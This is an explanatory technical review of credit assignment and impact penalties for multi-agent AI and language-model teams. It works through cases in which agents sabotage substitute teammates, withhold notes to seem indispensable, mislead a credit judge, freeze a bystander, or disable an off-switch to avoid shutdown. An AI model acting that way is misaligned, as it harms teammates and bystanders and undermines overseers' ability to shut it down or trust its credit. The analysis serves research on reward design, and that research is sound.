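The real teams found so few contradictions that the thresholds were much lower, at about 5 per cent for an untrained team of four. Overlap probably also contributed to the harm. When two agents find the same contradiction, the own-success reward gives both full credit, so neither has a reason to look elsewhere. The true claims then duplicate one another while distinct wrong claims accumulate, which would explain how the team's recall fell even though each agent had become better at searching.

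The threshold argument doesn't explain why precision also collapsed under the team reward, because there a claim raises an agent's expected reward exactly when it helps the team. The likelier cause is the noise that affects any shared reward. He and colleagues illustrate this noise with three agents and a simpler score. After rescaling, a true claim earns the team 4 points and a wrong one loses it 1. The last column adds counterfactual credit for the same claims.

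| Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: two true, one of them also found by agent 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 2: the shared true claim and one wrong | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent 3: three wrong | −3 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| **Sum** | **8** | **12** | **4** | **0** |

Under the team reward, agent 3 gets the same 4 points as the agents that found something, so training reinforces its wrong claims along with their true ones. Shapley credit counts each wrong claim against the agent that made it and divides the credit for the shared finding between the two agents that reported it.

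Dividing the credit only weakens the incentive to copy, although He and colleagues argue that it removes it. An agent that repeats a teammate's finding still gets half of its value, much as C got 4 for joining a job that two others had covered. Their method partly remedies this by passing half of each positive share to any teammates whose messages the agent cites, but a copier that left out the citation would keep the whole share. Counterfactual credit gives neither the copier nor the original finder anything for that claim. He and colleagues didn't train a team on counterfactual credit, so their experiment doesn't show which rule works better.

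The choice of score also matters. When He and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own recall, which wrong claims can't reduce, the number of claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36 and precision in training fell from 34 to 5 per cent. A fixed penalty for wrong claims, half as large as the reward for a true one, raised precision from 28 per cent to between 42 and 54 per cent, but the agents reported fewer claims and withheld correct ones too.

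Shapley credit improved results, but the gain was limited. Even the best team of four found fewer than 2 of the 20 contradictions on average. In teams of eight, Shapley credit raised $F_1$ only from 19.5 to 20.1, because it mostly made the reports more reliable and did little to help teams find more contradictions. A quarter of the reward's weight was also on the team's score, so the reward wasn't pure Shapley credit.

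### Steady contributions and decisive ones

In He and colleagues' task, each member contributed a list of claims that a program could check one by one. Discussion is harder to divide up this way. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, the January 2026 paper which found that Shapley-style credit rewarded consensus-building, compared credit rules on rare-disease diagnosis. Three copies of GPT-5 acted as medical specialists and discussed each patient for up to three rounds, and a coordinator then produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

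The credit rule picked out the most valuable remarks from 30 cases, and a language model turned the top quarter into short written lessons. In later cases, the specialists could retrieve the lessons that seemed relevant. Because the models' weights weren't trained, the comparison shows which remarks each rule selects, not how agents change when they pursue the credit.

| How the remarks were credited | Correct diagnosis ranked first | In the top three | In the top ten |
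|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, divided according to a judge's grades | 39% | 51% | 75% |
| Counterfactual credit | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Shapley-style credit | 35% | 49% | 75% |

Counterfactual credit barely differed from the judge's grades. Shapley-style credit did worse at putting the right disease first, at 35 per cent. This only matched the best multi-agent system that used no lessons, and a single model working alone without lessons reached 39 per cent. Shapley-style credit favoured advice such as to integrate colleagues' comments coherently. The other rules were better at selecting advice that changed the ranking, such as to move poorly supported subtypes of a disease down the list.

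The three-agent job shows how averaging over orders can produce this preference. Suppose that in three runs, one agent joins two others who could do the job without it. Another agent works in only one run, but with a single partner, so the job would have failed without it.

| | Shapley credit | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant in three runs | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 0 |
| Pivotal in one run | 6 | 12 |

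Shapley credit ranks the redundant agent higher because small amounts keep accumulating, whereas counterfactual credit counts only the run in which an agent made the difference. The paper gives a similar explanation for its results. But its Shapley estimates use a limited number of orderings, which adds noise, so some of the shortfall may come from the estimates rather than the rule. All the lessons also came from the same small number of cases, and another 30 patients might have produced a different ranking.

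### Credit assigned by a judge

Shapley credit becomes impractical once agents talk to one another, because each agent's answer then depends on who else is on the team. To find out what a smaller team would have achieved, the trainer has to run it. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) therefore uses Shapley credit only for teams whose members answer separately. For teams that communicate, it has a language model estimate each agent's contribution from the conversation and the final answer.

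The system combines these estimates with the quality of the final answer to update each agent's credibility score, and gives more weight to credible agents on the next question. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on teams in which three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. In one such team, based on Qwen2.5 7B, the scores raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65 to 75.5 per cent, so judged credit can evidently identify saboteurs well enough to be useful.

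Distinguishing a pivotal agent from a redundant one is a different task, and a judge may not attempt it. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave three 2024 OpenAI models descriptions of two contestants trying to lift a box together. Each description stated the contestants' strength, how hard they tried, the force they produced and whether they lifted the box. The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how much credit or bonus each contestant deserved.

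Across 55 scenarios, the force each contestant produced best predicted the models' decisions. Its correlation with bonuses after a successful lift was 0.71 for GPT-4o mini, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-4. Measures of whether a contestant could have changed the outcome predicted the models' decisions less well. People who saw the same scenarios gave bonuses mainly for effort, so they weren't applying counterfactual credit either.

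Suppose lifting a box takes a force of 5, and one contestant pushes with 6 and the other with 3. The first contestant could have lifted the box alone, so the second contestant's counterfactual credit is 0. A judge that divides the bonus in proportion to force would still give the second contestant a third of it. In a team of language models, such a judge would reward an agent for repeating work or adding to a discussion that had already reached the answer. Newer models may judge differently, but a trainer who wants counterfactual credit can't assume that a judge will assign it.

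Agents can also learn to impress the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding the contribution scores from the agents. That may work while the agents' weights stay fixed, but it wouldn't work in training, which reinforces whatever raised an agent's score even if the agent never sees the score.

A trainer can still use a judge without asking it to divide the credit. The judge scores the team's work twice, once as it is and once with the agent's contribution replaced, and the agent's reward is the difference. Undeserved points that the team would have received anyway cancel out, though an agent can still gain by adding material that misleads the judge. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford course project by Park, found that counterfactual credit left a smaller gap between judged and true success than either a team reward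 or individual grades.

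## Making one's absence costly

An agent can raise its counterfactual credit by making the team do worse in its absence, even if it adds nothing to the actual result. The proof that counterfactual credit agrees with the team reward depends on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the baseline, which rules this out. That assumption fails when an agent can break a teammate's tools or withhold useful knowledge.

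### Disabling a teammate

Suppose agents A and B can each do a job worth 1 without help. A disables B, for example by revoking B's access to a database, and does the job.

| | B can still work | A has disabled B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 |
| A's team reward | 1 | 1 |
| A's Shapley credit | 1/2 | 1 |
| A's counterfactual credit | 0 | 1 |

While A and B can both work, the job would get done without A, so A's counterfactual credit is 0. A's Shapley credit is 1/2, because A adds 1 only in the order where it arrives first. Once B can't work, the job still gets done, but it would fail without A. A is now pivotal and adds 1 in both orders, so both credits rise to 1.

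Sabotage can pay even when it harms the team. Let A produce $a$ alone, B produce $b$ alone, and the two together produce $w$. If A disables B, the team produces $a$ and both kinds of credit give all of it to A. Before that, A's counterfactual credit is $w - b$ and its Shapley credit is $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(w - b)$. Either way, A gains by disabling B exactly when

$$a + b > w,$$

which is to say, when the two agents are substitutes. If each produces 8 alone and they produce 10 together, disabling B lowers the outcome from 10 to 8. It raises A's Shapley credit from 5 to 8 and its counterfactual credit from 2 to 8. If the job needs both agents, A loses everything by disabling B. Arrival payments never reward waiting when contributions are substitutes, but here substitutes are the dangerous case.

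These figures assume that the trainer imagines A's absence after the sabotage, when B is already out of action.

### The claim that sabotage doesn't pay

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training teams of language models with Shapley credit. They argue that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating a teammate's work and can't increase its share by sabotaging others. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments for later.

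The point about duplication is wrong for small teams. An agent's marginal contribution is zero if it duplicates work that the rest of the team has already done, but Shapley credit also counts the orders in which that agent arrives first. Each of two interchangeable agents therefore gets half the value of the job, as with the repeated findings in the work of He and colleagues. In a team of ten where any one agent could do the job, the nine that aren't needed would together get nine tenths of the value.

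Yang, Mallick and colleagues argue that sabotage lowers the value of coalitions, and with it the total to be divided. But the total is the value of the whole team, which can stay the same while the value of a smaller group falls. When A disables B, the value of B alone drops from 1 to 0, but the team still produces 1. They also rely on the efficiency and symmetry axioms to deter agents from suppressing others. Efficiency fixes only the sum of the credits, and symmetry guarantees B the same credit as A only while the two are interchangeable, which they no longer are once A has disabled B. Their method also uses a judge to divide each agent's credit among its messages, but this leaves the agent's total unchanged, so it can't remove a gain from sabotage.

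Their way of running the comparison does better than their argument. To find out what a smaller team would have achieved, they replay the recorded run up to the removed agent's first turn, then let the remaining agents continue afresh. When A is the removed agent, the replay stops before A can do any damage, so B works normally in the imagined run. In the example with 8, 8 and 10, the coalition values after sabotage are then 8 for A alone, 8 for B alone and 8 for both. A's Shapley credit is

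$$\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12\,(8 - 8) = 4,$$

compared with 5 if it had left B alone. A now loses by sabotage, because the baseline comes from before the sabotage. Shapley credit would not have ensured this by itself.

### Leaving no notes

An agent can also make itself indispensable by leaving something undone. Suppose an agent can choose whether to document its work as it goes. If it does, the team earns 11, or 8 if the agent then leaves. If it doesn't, the team earns 10, or nothing if the agent leaves. The others would also have earned nothing if the agent had never been there.

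| | Writes notes | Writes none |
|---|---|---|
| Team's result | 11 | 10 |
| Result if the agent then leaves | 8 | 0 |
| Result if the agent had never been there | 0 | 0 |
| **Credit measured from the state reached** | **3** | **10** |
| **Credit measured against absence from the start** | **11** | **10** |

If the trainer measures credit from the state the team has reached, the agent loses 7 in credit by writing notes that are worth 1 to the team. If the trainer instead compares the team's result with what the others would have earned had the agent been absent from the start, writing the notes gains the agent 1, the same as the team. The agent would still gain 1 if the others could have earned something alone, since the trainer would subtract that amount from the agent's credit whether or not it wrote the notes.

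To see why, let $W(x)$ be the team's result after the agent chooses $x$, and $L(x)$ the result if the agent leaves after making that choice. Credit measured from the state reached is

$$W(x) - L(x).$$

The agent gains as much from lowering $L$ by 1 as from raising $W$ by 1. The notes raise $W$ by 1 but $L$ by 8. Disabling B in the first example left $W$ unchanged and lowered $L$ by 1.

The notes may be worth more than 1 to the designer, because agents sometimes fail or leave. If this agent leaves one time in ten, the team earns 10.7 on average with notes and 9 without. To encourage agents to prepare for this, a trainer can make them drop out in some training runs and score what the team actually achieves. $W$ then includes the benefit of the notes.

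### Fixing the baseline before the agent acts

In general, the subtracted outcome must not depend on the choice the agent is getting credit for. One way to ensure this is to start the imagined run before that choice. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which divides credit among the steps of a run, takes its baseline outcome from a separate run with newly sampled actions. The credited action can't influence that run, and the paper proves that the average update is then the same as if the reward were the actual outcome.

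Wolpert and Tumer found a more general solution in the 1990s. They define an agent's effect set as everything in the system, at any later time, that would change if the agent acted differently. They fix every part of this set at an arbitrary value in the subtracted term. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) states a theorem that, whatever the system's dynamics, an agent that increases this credit never lowers the team's result. In the documentation example, the effect set includes the notes and everything that teammates do differently because of them. Removing only the agent's own later work isn't enough, because the notes would remain in the imagined outcome.

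This protection makes the credit noisier. If an agent affects almost everything that happens later, the subtracted term is nearly constant from run to run, so subtracting it removes little of the noise that counterfactual credit was meant to remove. A planner that acts first is likely to have this problem, while a worker with a narrow task may not.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as the start. If a team of coding agents works on the same software for months, each job begins with whatever the last one left behind. If a trainer re-runs only today's job without the agent, the baseline will still contain yesterday's problems, such as missing notes and revoked permissions. To remove them, the trainer would have to restore the software, accounts and files to an earlier state, or evaluate the whole series of jobs together.

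### What trained agents did with step-by-step credit

Many training methods compute an agent's credit at each step from the situation the team has reached. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* presents one such method, Dr.Reinforce, which subtracts the reward for the agent's average action. This avoids penalizing the agent for the notes but gives it no credit for their later benefit. The method's convergence proof does not account for the agent's influence on later situations.

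Suppose the agent decides about the notes at step 1 and then, at step 2, works half the time and does nothing otherwise. With notes, the step-2 reward is 11 if it works and 8 if it doesn't. Subtracting the average, 9.5, leaves a credit of +1.5 or −1.5. Without notes, the reward is 10 or 0 and the credit is +5 or −5. The credit at step 2 averages zero in both cases, so on average the agent learns nothing from it about whether the notes helped. The same is true of any later benefit, since credit measured against the agent's own average action always averages zero.

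Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, identified this bias and measured what happens when a trainer reduces it. In their method, the credit for an action at time $t$ starts from the sum

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \left( r_{t+l} - \beta^{\,l+1}\, \bar r^{\,i}_{t+l} \right),$$

where $r$ is the team reward at each step, $\bar r^{\,i}$ is what it would have been on average over agent $i$'s possible actions at that step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The setting $\beta$ runs from 0, which gives the ordinary team reward, to 1, which gives full difference rewards.

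The same averaging as in the example gives a reward that arrives $l$ steps after the action, for $l \ge 1$, a fraction $1 - \beta^{\,l+1}$ of its proper weight. With $\beta = 1$, this fraction is zero. With $\beta = 0.95$, it is about 10 per cent for a benefit one step later and about 43 per cent for a benefit ten steps later. Li, Xie and Lu also describe an unbiased version, which subtracts the average only for the current step and gives all later rewards their full weight. In the documentation example, this version gives the correct advantage of 1 for writing notes.

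They tested the method in three kinds of task, with five training runs for each setting:

- **A 16-step game with 16 agents.** Only one agent's action counted at each step, and nobody's action affected later steps. Higher values of $\beta$ worked better, as one would expect when there are no later effects to miss.
- **Moving into position.** Teams of three to five agents had to cover landmarks, form a line or form a polygon. Full difference rewards often led to fast early learning but usually finished below $\beta = 0.95$, and sometimes below the plain team reward.
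- **StarCraft battles.** Full difference rewards were unstable and did poorly. The best setting was 0.6 on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

The positioning tasks are the best evidence that the bias matters in practice. Li, Xie and Lu blame the method's weak final performance there mainly on the bias rather than on errors in the network that learned the subtracted rewards, because those rewards depended on distances the agents could see. They think the errors mattered more in StarCraft. None of these tasks gave agents a way to disable a teammate or withhold knowledge, so the results show agents drifting away from the team's goal but not making themselves indispensable.

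*Who Deserves the Reward?* trains a team of language models with SHARP, a method that calculates each worker's credit by masking its messages in a finished run. The trained team had a higher share of worker calls with positive credit than an ordinary team (13.0 per cent against 11.0) and a lower share with negative credit (4.4 per cent against 5.5). The paper interprets this as better coordination, which is probably right, because the team's answers also became more accurate. But a worker's credit can also rise because the planner has become worse at coping without it. A trainer could check for this by tracking the team's accuracy with the worker masked. If that falls during training while the full team's accuracy stays the same, the team has only become more dependent on the worker.

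### Rewarding influence over other agents

Some researchers have rewarded agents directly for affecting what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an influence bonus to each agent's own reward. If agent $k$ takes action $a^k$ in a situation $s$, its bonus is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s)\,\bigr].$$

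The first distribution gives agent $j$'s likely actions after what $k$ actually did. The second averages over what $k$ might have done instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference also used in the work on lazy language-model agents.

Groups of five agents trained in two games in which each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

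| Reward in training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Plus influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Plus influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Plus influence, estimated by each agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

The influence bonus improved the result in every case, though each figure comes from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. An agent rewarded only for its own apples never opened the box, while one with the influence bonus opened it in 88 per cent of runs.

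But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the influence helps or harms. Suppose an agent sends one of two equally likely signals, and its teammate turns left on one and right on the other. The agent's bonus is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whether the signal leads the teammate to apples or away from them. An agent that always behaves the same way gets no bonus, however useful it is, because its actual behaviour is the same as its average behaviour. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways, although the bonus increased cooperation in their games.

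"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that messages are safer than physical actions because the listener can ignore them. The listener's actions were trained only on its own reward, so a message should influence it only if the message is useful. Consistent with this, agents that were more strongly influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But this protection depends on repeated contact, which lets listeners learn to ignore a liar. It also depends on the listener having a choice, so it doesn't cover physical actions such as locking a door.

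### Rewarding empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's own actions determine what happens to it. In the version used here, it is the mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the state that follows,

$$E = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. An agent that picks at random among four moves leading to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits over one step. If every move leaves it in the same place, it has none. Researchers have proposed training assistants to maximise a person's empowerment because this doesn't require knowing the person's goals.

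*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) studied how this affects other people nearby. Its experiments placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which moved once they reached it. The assistant's reward was either the user's empowerment over three steps or progress towards the goal it inferred for the user. Neither reward took the bystander into account.

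The table shows how often each kind of assistant, once trained, left the bystander with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Each kind was tested in 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
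| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The effect depended on the reward as well as on the assistant's abilities. In the layout that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues examined with freezing, the assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. They suggest that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may be why freezing was less attractive under that reward.

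The assistant also got in the way without freezing anyone. In one layout, the empowerment-trained assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would have had no effect. (The same choice of baseline matters for impact penalties.)

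In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and didn't change it significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The disempowerment rate of 96 per cent is far above the 27 to 56 per cent in the table for assistants trained on the user's empowerment, so these layouts may not be typical.

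These assistants are the closest observed case to the sabotage in the opening example, because they learned to disable another agent when their reward gave them a reason to. But they weren't trying to become pivotal, and the bystander wasn't a teammate who could have done their job. The calculation implies that an agent would disable a substitute to increase its own credit, but none of the experiments in this section tested this. A direct test could use the same grids, with a freeze action and two robots that can each do the job. If the calculation is right, the robots should learn to freeze each other when the trainer measures credit from the state reached after the freezing, but not when the imagined run starts before it.

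Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that making a teammate certain of what to do can be more valuable to the team than giving it more options. In their example, one agent steps on a key that opens a shorter path, and its teammate becomes more likely to take that path. Their measure goes through the agents' chosen actions one at a time and records how each one changes the uncertainty of teammates whose actions come later in the order. It then averages over the possible orders, much as Shapley credit does.

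Selmonaj and colleagues use this measure to analyse trained agents, not to reward them. As a reward, it could have the same weakness as influence. If a teammate is equally likely to take either of two routes, its choice has 1 bit of uncertainty. An agent can remove that uncertainty by opening a shortcut that the teammate will always take or by blocking one of the routes.

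## Penalties on an agent's counterfactual impact

Trainers sometimes want an agent to make less of a difference. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break vases on the way, but its task reward may not account for them, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty deducts reward according to how much the agent's actions change the world. It uses the same kind of comparison as counterfactual credit, but with the sign reversed.

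Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\beta$ is a weight. The weight leaves room for changes that the task needs. A robot can walk round a vase at the cost of a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. It can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

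### Measuring the change

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which measures how much the agent has reduced its access to every possible state. Let

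$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. With $\gamma_r$ slightly below 1, $R$ is close to 1 for states nearby, lower for distant ones and 0 for states the agent can never reach. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, an agent in state $x$ with baseline $b$ pays its average loss of access:

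$$d(x; b) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}}{|\mathcal{S}|}.$$

One test used a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to one side, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple reversibility measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. With relative reachability it took the longer one, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

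Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ besides its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

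$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough. They explain this by saying that most goals depend on the same things, so a broken machine hinders every goal that uses it, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

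Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, and one gridworld illustrates why. The agent is about to be shut down and can reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch. Disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, because a switched-off agent can't achieve anything. Relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, didn't deter the agent from disabling the switch, but attainable utility preservation did.

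The weight $\lambda$ still has to be chosen carefully. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary reward, so the fraction in the formula was 1 and the penalty was $\lambda$. The goal was worth 1, so the agent's net reward for reaching it was $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

### Three baselines and their faults

Both measures need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that each of the usual baselines gives the agent a reason to do something silly or harmful.

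| Baseline | The comparison | The fault it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Preventing changes that others make |
| Inaction throughout | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the good effect of a finished task |
| Inaction from the present step | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Causing harm that arrives later |

**Starting state.** In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to its goal. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent therefore loses reward if the person eats, so it took the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

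**Inaction throughout.** This baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase would have smashed if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Say the penalty is 1 for each step it stays intact. An agent that rescues the vase with 18 steps to go and then stands still ends with 32. An agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt is penalised for only two steps and ends with 48. Several of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested led the agent to put the vase back.

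Fixing the baseline before the agent acts was the remedy for agents that make themselves indispensable, but it causes a problem for impact penalties. Credit compares how good two outcomes are, so saving a vase counts in the agent's favour. An impact penalty can count the saved vase as a change like any other, and so penalize the agent for saving it.

**Inaction from the present step.** The trainer compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same time as it earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back. This version avoided the faults in both the sushi and vase gridworlds, but it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. Just afterwards the vase is intact, as it would have been had the agent done nothing. By the time the vase smashes, it would have smashed even if the agent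 had stood still at that step, so no single action appears to have broken it.

The usual fix is to imagine the agent doing nothing for a while, both after taking the action and after skipping it. The vase then smashes in one imagined future and not in the other. This can greatly change the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so comparing a single step gives a penalty of 1 before scaling. Following both futures to the shutdown gives about 250 at their usual discount rate.

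Looking further ahead still leaves problems. Once the vase is on the belt, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a penalty on every kind of change penalizes the agent for taking it off again. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee all over the car incurs no penalty compared with this baseline. A default such as "keep following the road" would fix this example, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

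These gridworlds mostly test whether a penalty introduces new faults. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase task, so passing that test doesn't mean a penalty improved anything. Krakovna and colleagues' agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and they computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is impossible in environments much larger than these small gridworlds.

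### The method in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly reused these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews the same three baselines and uses inaction from the present step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in terms of penalties for departing from inaction, with examples from 2017 to 2020.

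Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the idea to language-model agents. Their main change is to replace the auxiliary goals in the penalty with scores from several weaker overseers. They also raise or lower the penalty's weight automatically according to how often things go wrong. Designers therefore no longer need to compute $Q_i$ for every goal or guess the weight. However, the penalty still compares the agent's action with a default, so the choice of default matters as much as before.

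### When two agents cause the same damage

All of this work treats any other agents as part of the environment. Suppose instead that agents A and B both have impact penalties, and either can cause damage of 10 by taking a shortcut. If both take it, the damage is still 10.

| What happens | Damage | A's impact | B's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A takes the shortcut | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both take it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
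| Only A takes it, but B would have done so otherwise | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both agents take the shortcut, either one alone would have caused the same damage, so each has an impact of 10 − 10 = 0 and neither is penalized. For the same reason, none of the three workers got credit for a job that needed only two. In the last row, the baseline includes B's reaction to A's absence. Only one agent acts in that case, and it causes damage, but neither agent is penalized.

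Suppose the shortcut is worth 3 to each agent and the penalty has a weight of 1. An agent that takes the shortcut alone ends with 3 − 10 = −7. If both take it, each ends with 3. So there are two Nash equilibria, one where neither agent takes the shortcut and one where both do. In the second, the agents gain 6 between them while causing damage of 10. If A expects B to take the shortcut with probability $q$, A's expected penalty for taking it is $10(1-q)$, so A expects to gain by taking it whenever $q$ is above 0.7.

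Charging each agent for the whole damage doesn't help. When both take the shortcut, each ends with 3 − 10 = −7. If only one agent stops taking it, that agent ends with −10, because the other still causes the damage. This follows from the proof that counterfactual credit and the team reward have the same equilibria.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by waiting. If A can see what B is doing, it can wait until B has caused the damage or can no longer avoid causing it, and then take the shortcut without penalty. As with arrival payments, every agent wants to go last, but here the aim is to avoid a penalty rather than to collect credit. The waiting is harmless as long as nobody goes first. But once an accident or an agent without a penalty causes the damage, the penalty no longer deters the others.

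### Defining harm by comparison with absence

Philosophers know this difficulty from attempts to define harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity that an algorithm can use. If $\bar a$ is a default action and $U$ is the person's utility, the harm done by action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$ is

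$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a\} \,\big|\, a, x, y\bigr],$$

the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, given what actually happened. An agent that wants to avoid harm then maximises $U - \lambda h$. Unlike the penalties above, this one counts only changes for the worse, and only as they affect a person's utility.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. The definition explains this preference, because treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of those killed by treatment 2, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without treatment.

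Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that comparing an action with its absence gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, yet the drone surely harmed them. Beckers and colleagues count an action as harming a person only if the person ends up below some default level of utility and the action is an actual cause of this. They test for an actual cause by changing the action while holding some other facts as they really were. The rebels didn't kill anyone, and if that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them.

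The two definitions also give different results for the treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares each choice with all the alternatives and takes being cured as the default.

| Choice | Patients who survive | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with all alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
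| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

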